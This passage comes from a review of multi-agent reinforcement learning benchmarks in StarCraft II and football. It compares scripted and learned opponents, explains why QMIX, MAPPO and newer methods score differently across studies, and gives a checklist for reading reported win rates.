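The kiting maps were an exception. On the maps with three stalkers against three, four and five zealots, QPLEX teams trained against the original script won 36%, 51% and 86% of their battles against the mixture. MAPPO's win rate also rose, from 41% to 54%. Deng and colleagues explain that a team can beat three zealots by simply attacking, but must learn proper kiting to beat five, and kiting works against other scripts too. The pattern is less clear for QMIX, which did best against four zealots, and HAPPO won only against three.

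Some of the new scripts may also just be stronger. On 2m_vs_1z, two marines fight a zealot. The original zealot turns on whichever marine is shooting, so the marines can alternate their fire and keep it running back and forth. The SMAC-HARD zealot keeps chasing one marine, so that marine has to keep running while the other shoots. All five algorithms won at least 98% of these battles against the original script and none against the new ones, even after 10 million training steps. Deng and colleagues report separate results for each script only on 10m_vs_11m, so on the other maps we can't separate the effect of mixing the scripts from the effect of changing them.

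Later scores on SMAC-HARD are higher, but mostly on the easier maps. *MARPO* (Wu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) modifies MAPPO so that each update also takes the next action into account and the clipping limits adjust to how far the policy has moved. After 10 million steps, MARPO won 87% of games on 3s5z, against 80% for MAT, and 74% on 10m_vs_11m, against 65% for QMIX. On the other four maps, it scored within one point of the best other method.

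None of those six maps is Super Hard. Among the algorithms Deng and colleagues tested, the best win rates on the Super Hard maps were 53% on MMM2, 31% on corridor, 26% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 13% on 27m_vs_30m and 6% on 6h_vs_8z. Against the original script, tuned versions of QMIX had won at least 93% of games on all five.

Researchers have since varied the enemy in other ways. *SLICR* adds trained enemy teams with frozen policies to SMAC-HARD. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses SMAX and changes several aspects of the enemy script's behavior while keeping the scenario the same. SMACv2 instead introduces new armies and positions but keeps the default enemy behavior.

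### StarCraft+: algorithms against algorithms

In *StarCraft+*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let learning algorithms control both armies. They compared five value-based methods (QMIX, VDN, QPLEX, QTRAN and IQL) and three policy-based methods (DOP, FOP and COMA). They did not include MAPPO or IPPO, which did so well against SMAC's scripted opponent.

In the paired mode, both teams learn while they fight each other. Each of the eight algorithms faced the other seven and a copy of itself for 10 million steps on seven maps with equal armies. The starting positions mirror each other, and each team sees the battle as if from the same side. Teams lose reward for their own casualties, and both receive a penalty if time runs out, which discourages them from avoiding the fight.

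In the mixed mode, one team learns while its opponent changes at random from episode to episode. The nine possible opponents are SMAC's built-in opponent and one frozen team from each of the eight algorithms. Training lasted 2 million steps on ten maps, and on three of them the opponent has extra units.

In the paired mode, DOP had the best average and COMA the worst, with QMIX, VDN and QPLEX close behind DOP by the end of training. For most of training, DOP led on four maps and QMIX on two. The value-based methods generally improved over time, while the policy-based ones tended to decline after a good start. In the mixed mode, DOP's average win rate reached about 80%, but COMA and IQL stayed below 40% on some maps, such as 25m.

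Li and colleagues don't rank all eight algorithms against the built-in script, so only a partial comparison is possible. Four of the eight were also tested in SMAC's 2019 experiments, where QMIX did best overall, VDN came second, and IQL and COMA were far behind. In Li and colleagues' results, QMIX is still near the top and COMA is still at the bottom. VDN is closer to QMIX than it was in 2019, but Hu and colleagues had already found that better training settings closed much of that gap against the script. For these four, the choice of opponent seems to change the order very little.

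Replacing the script with a trained opponent makes 5m_vs_6m much harder. Li and colleagues gave COMA the six marines and had every algorithm fight it with five. Even DOP lost almost every battle, and only QMIX made occasional progress. Against the script, QMIX and VDN each won 70% of battles on this map in 2019. COMA was the weakest of the eight algorithms, so the script apparently makes poor use of its extra marine.

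Li and colleagues also tested whether training against learned opponents produces stronger teams than training against the script. They trained each algorithm in the paired mode, in the mixed mode and against the script, then had the teams from the first two groups fight the script-trained teams. Teams trained against other algorithms won more often, and the paired mode was slightly better than the mixed one, which its longer training could explain. The test also favoured both groups, because the script-trained teams had never met a learned opponent.

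In a second test, closer to the question raised by policies A and B, QMIX and DOP teams from the mixed mode fought the script on four maps. They usually learned to beat it faster than teams trained only against the script, although on 8m they ended slightly below the script-trained teams' 100%. But the script was one of the mixed-mode teams' nine training opponents. Policy B had not trained against the script, which may be why it failed.

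### Self-play and public rankings in football

Song and colleagues released a training system for GRF that adds new opponents as the team improves. One of its methods, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), works as follows:

1. Start with a small population of policies.
2. Choose how often each one should appear as an opponent.
3. Train a new policy to do as well as possible against that mixture.
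4. Add it to the population and repeat.

Because the population included both A and the built-in team, a new policy could not succeed by exploiting A alone. In one five-a-side trial, the newest policy's Elo rating, a score based on match results, rose from round to round. TiZero's self-play uses a similar idea.

A growing population doesn't guarantee steady progress, however. In the same group's *Empirical Study*, the sixteenth team in such a series lost to the built-in team. PSRO also needs a new training run for every policy, and an eleven-a-side run of 100 million steps took about 12 hours on 200 processors and two A100 graphics cards. Song and colleagues list the amount of computation and the many sources of randomness among the reasons such training is hard to reproduce.

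They also set up a public ranking on JIDI, an online evaluation platform. Users submit agents, the platform plays them against each other, and the ranking changes with the results. The agents meet opponents that weren't available in training, and users can download replays to look for weaknesses. By September 2023 it had these totals:

| Match type | Users | Agents | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-a-side | 109 | 372 | 24,520 |
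| Eleven-a-side | 119 | 486 | 23,562 |

An average eleven-a-side agent had played about 97 matches, a far more varied test than any number of matches against one script. But 486 agents form 117,855 possible pairs, so at least 80% of the pairs had never met. A ranking therefore depends on predicting the results of those matches from results against other opponents, and the case of A and B shows how wrong such predictions can be.

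*MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new game and a tournament that avoids most of these gaps by keeping the field small. In the game, teams of five fight with different abilities, such as healing and stunning. Each month, new entrants train from scratch with the same limits on computing time and game steps. Each challenger then plays 200 games against each of the nine strongest entrants so far, on maps kept out of training, and replaces the lowest-rated one if it earns a higher rating. The organisers plan to release every entrant as a training opponent.

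In its trial season, six learned teams and three scripts played 7,200 games, and all six learned teams finished above the scripts. The winner, a version of IPPO with memory, won 579 of its 600 games against the scripts. It then lost all three games to an expert human who had designed the game, so even a varied set of opponents can fail to expose a team's weaknesses.

### The case for a fixed opponent

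A fixed script is easy to reproduce, so researchers in 2026 can test a team against the same enemy that was used in 2019. In the paired mode of StarCraft+, an algorithm's score also depends on how well its rivals learn. If two teams improve equally, both stay at about 50%, and the average over all pairings can never exceed 50% because every win is another team's loss. Researchers therefore can't tell from these scores whether the field as a whole has improved.

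A fixed mixture of opponents keeps much of this advantage. On the six SMAC-HARD maps that Wu and colleagues used, their MAPPO results were all within four points of Deng and colleagues' results. LDSA's results were less consistent, with 94% in one study and 44% in the other on 2s_vs_1sc. Both studies used the same benchmark, so differences in training are a likely cause.

The argument about computation applies more to training than to testing. The 7,200 games of the MARL-BattleGrounds trial season took 8.2 minutes on one graphics card. GRF is slower, but Kurach and colleagues measured about 140 million steps a day on a six-core machine. At that speed, 7,200 full matches would take under four hours, plus the time the policies need to choose their actions. Training a new population of opponents takes far more computation, but researchers can share frozen ones, as Song and colleagues did with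 some of their football teams.

A fixed script also means researchers don't have to agree on which opponents to use, but the score then depends entirely on one opponent. The script is still fairly reliable for a rough comparison of learning algorithms. In the SMAC-HARD averages, LDSA, QMIX and MAPPO were the top three against both the script and the mixture. Results on individual maps are less reliable. On 2s3z after 2 million steps, QMIX won 97% of games against the script but 34% against the mixture, while MAPPO won 94% and 70%.

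A score against one script is much weaker evidence of how well a trained team can fight or play football. Teams trained on SMAC's original script won 12% of their games or less, on average, when Deng and colleagues changed the enemy's behavior. A reasonable compromise is to keep the script for training and comparison, then test the finished teams against a published set of frozen opponents they haven't faced. Researchers would have to renew that set from time to time, because once they start choosing methods by their results against it, they are tuning to a fixed opponent again.

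## The same algorithms on both benchmarks, and why scores disagree between studies

SMAC and GRF both give a team of agents one shared reward and a scripted opponent. They differ in almost everything else.

| | SMAC | SMACv2 | GRF drills | GRF matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What an agent sees | Units within a radius of 9 | Units within its own type's sight range | By default, every player and the ball | By default, every player and the ball |
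| Randomness | Fixed start, little afterwards | Random unit types and starting positions | Random kick results and opponent choices | Random kick results and opponent choices |
| Standard reward | Damage, kills and winning | Damage, kills and winning | Goals, with an optional bonus for ground gained | Goals, with an optional bonus for ground gained |
| Longest episode | 70 steps on 5m_vs_6m, 180 on MMM2 | 200 steps on typical maps | 400 steps | 3,000 steps |
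| Learning agents | 2 to 27 | 5, 10 or 20 | Usually 2 to 10 | Usually 4 or 10 |
| Source of difficulty | Armies and terrain | Army size and extra enemy units | Starting positions and number of defenders | Team size and the opponent's strength setting |
| Main skill | Focus fire and positioning | Adapting to the armies drawn | Finishing an attack | Attacking, defending and winning the ball back |

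The SMAC and SMACv2 step limits are the ones that Zhou and colleagues list for their experiments with GRASP.

### Why QMIX falls behind in football

QMIX and MAPPO are a natural pair to compare because researchers have tested both widely. On SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues found that QMIX generally did best, with MAPPO close behind on most maps. In the football comparison by Song and colleagues, QMIX trailed MAPPO by 25 percentage points in the hard counter-attack and by 30 in the corner drill, and it never won a five-a-side match. However, MAPPO beat QMIX on the five-unit Protoss map in *MAGIC*, and QMIX was slightly ahead in football's pass-and-shoot scenario.

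The number of joint actions can't be the main reason QMIX does worse in football, as Song and colleagues suspected it was. Ten agents with 18 actions each have about 3.6 trillion joint actions on MMM2, and ten footballers with 19 actions each have about 6.1 trillion. Hu and colleagues got QMIX to win 100% of its battles on MMM2, but it scored from only 20% of corners. Five-a-side has about 130,000 joint actions, roughly half as many as 5m_vs_6m, where the tuned QMIX won 90% of its battles.

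Episode length is a better explanation for the full matches. With a discount factor of 0.99, which the GRASP and S2Q experiments both used, a reward 70 steps away keeps 49% of its value. At 400 steps it keeps 2%, and at 3,000 steps practically nothing. QMIX also builds each estimate on its own estimate for a later step, so errors can accumulate over more steps in a longer episode. But length doesn't explain the results on the drills. QMIX won 20% of episodes in Corner and 87% in 3 vs 1 with keeper, although both have a limit of 400 steps.

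There is good evidence that rare rewards hurt value-based methods. Zhao and colleagues rewarded their football teams only for goals. In their study, QPLEX won 97% of its battles on MMM2 but scored in 11% of its attempts at the 3 vs 1 drill. Song and colleagues also rewarded moving the ball forward, and QPLEX scored in 82% of its attempts at the same drill. The two studies used different inputs and training too, so the reward may not account for the whole gap.

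A comparison within the EMTC study avoids that problem. When Zhao and colleagues gave QPLEX their memory bonus for reaching promising states, its score on 3 vs 1 rose from 11% to 91%, although the game itself still rewarded only goals. QPLEX could therefore learn the drill, but it seldom found a way to score without the bonus.

Rare rewards still can't explain why QMIX trailed MAPPO in Song and colleagues' comparison, because both received the bonus for advancing the ball. Unequal tuning might explain it, since QMIX's settings had mattered so much on SMAC. Settling this would require tuning both algorithms with equal effort on football. None of the four studies in the next part did so, because none ran both plain QMIX and MAPPO on the drills.

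### Four methods tested on both benchmarks

Each of these studies introduced a new method and tested it on SMAC maps and football drills.

| | AIR | S2Q | GRASP | EMTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Built on | QMIX | Weighted QMIX | MAPPO | QPLEX or CDS |
| SMAC maps | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Football drills | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Runs per task | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Football results | Curves | Curves | Curves | Final win rates |

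Zhou, Zhang and Fan (2024), in *AIR*, are a different group from the GRASP researchers. Their method trains a classifier to guess which agent produced a given history and action. Agent k then picks the action u that maximises

Qₖ(τ, u) − α log q(k | τ, u),

where q is the classifier's probability that the action came from agent k. If α is positive, the agent favours actions that the classifier wouldn't expect from it, so it tries unfamiliar things. If α is negative, it favours actions that set it apart from its teammates, which encourages the team to divide the work. The program adjusts α during training. On corridor, α peaked at around 1.5 million steps and turned negative after 2 million.

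RODE, one of AIR's rivals, gives agents roles and has each role explore only part of the possible actions. It finished slightly above AIR on corridor, a map that suits roles because some zealots can draw the enemy away while the others concentrate their attacks. In football, RODE dropped well behind AIR. The change of benchmark may not explain that drop, because a result on one map was a poor guide even to other maps in the same benchmark. RODE failed completely on two other SMAC maps, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 6h_vs_8z, and most of the rivals learned only one of the two harder football drills, which were "corner" and "run, pass and shoot".

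S2Q's lead was more consistent. Jo and colleagues found it ahead on SMAC, on both football drills, and on small sets of SMACv2 and SMAC-HARD maps. Over the six original SMAC maps it averaged 73%, compared with 44% for QMIX. During training, S2Q's agents exchange messages so that they all try the same alternative joint action at once. When each agent chose its alternative independently, the average fell to 46%, so nearly all of the benefit came from exploring together.

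Jo and colleagues tuned S2Q's own settings but left the shared ones at their defaults. In 2021, Hu and colleagues tuned QMIX for each map, and it averaged 96% on the same six maps. S2Q clearly improves on a default QMIX, but its scores don't show that it is better than a well-tuned one.

GRASP tries to stop the agents' updates from working against each other. It takes each agent's gradient gᵢ, the direction in which that agent would change its policy, and finds the shortest weighted average

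u* = Σ cᵢgᵢ, where every cᵢ ≥ 0 and they add up to 1.

Each agent then moves along gᵢ + u*. If two gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the shared direction u* is (½, ½). If they are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), u* is zero, and each agent follows its own gradient.

On MMM2, GRASP beat MAPPO by 25 points, a far larger lead than any it had on SMACv2. Zhou and colleagues expect smaller gains in very random games, because noisier gradients spread out more and make u* shorter. The SMACv2 results fit that expectation, but the football results fit it less well, since GRF is also random and GRASP finished above MAPPO on all three drills.

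The EMTC study by Zhao and colleagues allows the most direct comparison because it reports final win rates for seven methods on both benchmarks. The averages below cover six SMAC maps and three football drills. EMU is an earlier memory method, and CDS rewards agents for behaving differently from one another.

| Method | SMAC average | Football average |
|---|---|---|
| EMTC with CDS | 98% | 72% |
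| EMTC with QPLEX | 94% | 73% |
| EMU with CDS | 89% | 50% |
| EMU with QPLEX | 84% | 38% |
| CDS | 80% | 16% |
| QPLEX | 68% | 10% |
| QMIX | 63% | 24% |

SMAC results only partly predict football results here. The four methods with memory hold the top four places on both benchmarks, but they are all versions of one idea, which should help most when rewards are rare. Among the three methods without memory, QMIX is last on SMAC and first in football. The gaps between methods also differ in size, with CDS 4 points behind EMU with QPLEX on SMAC and 22 points behind it in football.

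So a general improvement, such as better exploration, can help on both benchmarks. But when one ordinary algorithm outperforms another on one benchmark, the results give much less reason to expect the same on the other.

### Two scores for MAPPO on MMM2

Comparing results from different papers is harder still, because the same algorithm can get very different scores on the same map. Yu and colleagues reported that MAPPO won 91% of its battles on MMM2. In the GRASP study, where MAPPO was the baseline, it won 71.7%, with a standard deviation of 21.8 points. Both groups trained it for up to 10 million steps.

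Part of the gap may arise because Yu and colleagues reported a median, while Zhou and colleagues reported the mean of three runs. If those three runs had ended at 87%, 87% and 41%, they would have the mean and standard deviation reported in the GRASP study, but their median would be 87%, only 4 points below the original result.

The same reasoning applies to 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where MAPPO's mean in the GRASP study was 61.9% and its median in the original study was 84%. Hypothetical runs of 86%, 86% and 13% would fit the GRASP mean, as would other combinations, so one failed run in three is enough to produce most of the disagreement. On 27m_vs_30m, where MAPPO rarely fails, the two studies agree to within a percentage point.

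Three runs are also too few for a firm comparison. With a standard deviation of 21.8 points, the standard error of MAPPO's mean on MMM2 is about 13 points, so GRASP's lead of 25 points is roughly two standard errors. On one SMACv2 map, the GRASP study reports a standard deviation of 0.000 for MAPPO. Three runs on randomised battles would almost never end with the same win rate, so the figure is probably from a single run or a mistake.

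Chance in the test battles also adds noise to the measured win rate. Zhao and colleagues tested each of five runs on 16 episodes, 80 in total. For a team with a true win rate of 50%, chance in those 80 episodes alone gives the measured rate a standard error of 5.6 percentage points.

### Training length, settings and best scores

Differences in training length often cause studies to disagree, though they didn't cause the disagreement over MMM2. Zhao and colleagues found that MAPPO learned slowly and erratically on three SMAC maps, but noted that with enough training it can match methods that reuse old games. Their comparison shows that EMTC learns faster than MAPPO, but provides little evidence about which would score higher after longer training.

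QPLEX has some of the largest disagreements. The EMTC and S2Q studies both ran it five times per map and reported means.

| Map | QPLEX in the EMTC study | QPLEX in the S2Q study | QPLEX with S2Q added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMM2 | 97% | 51% | 58% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 81% | 43% | 49% |
| corridor | 75% | 49% | 65% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 8% | 3% | 41% |

On the first three maps, QPLEX with S2Q's improvement scored lower than plain QPLEX had in the other study. S2Q appears to help when the last two columns, which come from the same study, are compared, but it usually appears to hurt when the last column is compared with the first. The comparison within one study is the fairer test of S2Q, but neither comparison shows how well QPLEX can do on these maps.

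The two groups used different code libraries, PyMARL and PyMARL2, which have different default settings. Results can also differ between studies that use the same library. Hu and colleagues, who wrote PyMARL2, reported that their VDN teams won at least 87% of games on MMM2. Jo and colleagues also used PyMARL2, but their VDN teams won no games on that map. Their agents had 64 units in the memory layer and reduced random exploration over 100,000 steps. Hu and colleagues had found that using more units and reducing exploration over more steps could help.

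No single setting suits every map. In the AIR experiments, Zhou and colleagues extended QMIX's exploration from 100,000 to 500,000 steps. With this change, QMIX did better on 6h_vs_8z but failed completely on corridor. A paper that uses one setting throughout will therefore report a lower QMIX average than one that tunes each map separately.

Scores also differ because some papers report the final win rate and others report the best one during training. A team with a steady 70% chance of winning each battle will typically score around 85% in the best of 25 tests of 32 battles each, purely by luck. Samvelyan and colleagues took the median of five runs before picking the best test, which would reduce the excess in this example from about 15 points to about 8.

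### Game versions, map choices and similar names

Battles can play out differently in different versions of StarCraft II. Zhou and colleagues chose version 4.6.2 for the AIR experiments over what they call "the simpler 4.10", while Zhao and colleagues used 4.10.0 for EMTC. According to SMAC's code repository, scores from different versions aren't always comparable, and the 2019 results came from 4.6.2.

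This makes it risky to compare a recent score with one from 2019, since some of the improvement may come from an easier game. It's unclear how much. The AIR study used only one version, so it doesn't measure the difference. Researchers could measure it by testing trained teams in both versions, then training new teams in each.

Averages also depend on the choice of maps. In the EMTC study, QMIX averaged 63% over all six maps, including the Easy map 1c3s5z and the Hard map 3s_vs_5z, but 53% over the four Super Hard maps alone. Football averages likewise depend on the choice of drills, and some studies make the problem worse by changing the rules and rewards while keeping the original drill names.

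Some of the benchmark names are easy to confuse. "SMAC-Hard+" is Jo and colleagues' label for six of the original SMAC maps (5m_vs_6m and the five Super Hard ones). "SMAC-HARD" is a separate benchmark by Deng and colleagues in which the enemy's script varies. Jo and colleagues tested on both and added "_Hard" to the map names for the second, so in their paper 5m_vs_6m is part of SMAC-Hard+ and 5m_vs_6m_Hard is part of SMAC-HARD. The title of the table with their VDN and QPLEX results says SMACv2, but every map in it is from the original SMAC.

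The EMTC paper contains a similar slip. Its abstract reports a gain over EMU of "up to 24%" on Super Hard maps, but the main text gives 24% as the average gain on three of them. In the paper's table, the largest gain is 24 percentage points, and the average across both versions of the method is about 17.

### Proposals for better reporting

In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reviewed 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022. They found that many left out measures of uncertainty or details needed to interpret the scores, and concluded that these gaps made the field's real rate of progress hard to judge.

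Their proposed protocol has these main parts:

- Train each algorithm 10 times per task.
- Use fixed training lengths: 2 million steps for methods that reuse old games, such as QMIX, and 20 million for those that don't, such as MAPPO.
- Test every 10,000 steps, with 32 episodes each time.
- Report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the scores, with a 95% confidence interval.
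- Take the best policy from each run and test it again on ten times as many episodes.

The last step helps correct for lucky best scores, because a policy that did well by chance will usually do worse on the new episodes. The interquartile mean limits the effect of a single failed run while hiding less variation than a median can.

The fixed training lengths are more debatable. Two million steps are too few for QMIX on several Super Hard maps, where Hu and colleagues used 10 million. Because MAPPO gets ten times as many steps, the comparison also can't show which method learns more from the same number of games. The unequal lengths make more sense if computing time is the main limit, since MAPPO can often process a step in less time.

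A follow-up audit, *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023), found that many of the problems remained, including missing uncertainty measures and evaluation details. Encouragingly, researchers had moved towards harder SMAC maps.

The four studies above all show how much their runs varied, which improves on the practice both audits criticised, but none used 10 runs for its main comparison.

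### The cost of a run

Ten runs per map take a lot of computing time. Hu and colleagues ran 10 million SMAC steps in 9 hours. At that speed, testing one algorithm on all fourteen maps would take one machine 26 days with five runs per map and more than 52 days with ten. Zhao and colleagues report about 15 hours for one EMTC run on corridor with an A100, a data-center graphics card. The GRASP researchers used a desktop processor and a single consumer graphics card, which may be why they stopped at three runs.

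Football simulates quickly, but training on it takes many more steps. Simulation alone would take 3.6 days for one of Ma and colleagues' 500-million-step drill runs, at the 140 million steps a day that Kurach and colleagues measured on a six-core machine. Ma and colleagues ran six drills with 20 seeds each, which would take about 430 machine-days for one algorithm. Researchers with less hardware have to use fewer runs, fewer tasks or shorter training, and each of these makes their scores harder to compare with those from other studies.

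The same number of steps also gives agents different amounts of experience on the two benchmarks. Ten million steps are enough for at least 55,000 battles on MMM2, but only about 3,300 full football matches.

### Why SMAX scores are not SMAC scores

Replacing the simulator can reduce computing time. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) is a library of environments that run directly on graphics cards, and it includes SMAX, a simplified version of SMAC. Researchers can train many teams in parallel on one card and complete far more runs in the same time, which makes it practical to use ten or more seeds.

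SMAX uses map names and unit types from SMAC and SMACv2 but has its own, simpler model of movement and combat. Its enemies also search for opponents using only what each unit can see, instead of heading for a fixed point as SMAC's do.

When the armies in SMAX are equal, a team that copied the enemy's script exactly would win about half of its battles, so a lower win rate means the team has failed to learn something the script already does. SMAC lacks this reference point because the enemy's script relies on orders and targeting rules that the agents don't have. A team with a 50% win rate there might play far better or far worse than the enemy.

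Researchers therefore can't directly compare one algorithm's 80% on a SMAX map with another's 80% on the SMAC map of the same name. SMAX is still reasonable for comparing algorithms with each other, especially when the alternative is three runs on SMAC. Researchers can find out whether its rankings match SMAC's only by training the same algorithms on both.

### How to read a reported win rate

These checks catch most of the problems above:

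- Find the exact benchmark and map list. "Hard" can refer to a difficulty label, a selection of maps or a different enemy.
- For StarCraft, look for the game version. For football, look for the reward, the inputs and the rule that ends the drill.
- Check whether each agent acted on its own observations, or whether the team shared information during play.
- Note the number of training steps and whether the curves were still rising at the end.
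- See whether the score is a mean or a median, and whether it describes the end of training or the best point.
- Count the runs. If there are only three to five and they vary by 20 points or more, a lead of 10 points is weak evidence.
- Look up the baseline's score in its original paper. If the new study's version is much weaker, compare the new method with the original score as well.
- Find out who tuned what. A new method with carefully chosen settings will often beat an old one with default settings, even if the new idea contributes little.
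- Look at the individual tasks before trusting an average, since one easy map or one complete failure can move it by 10 points or more.
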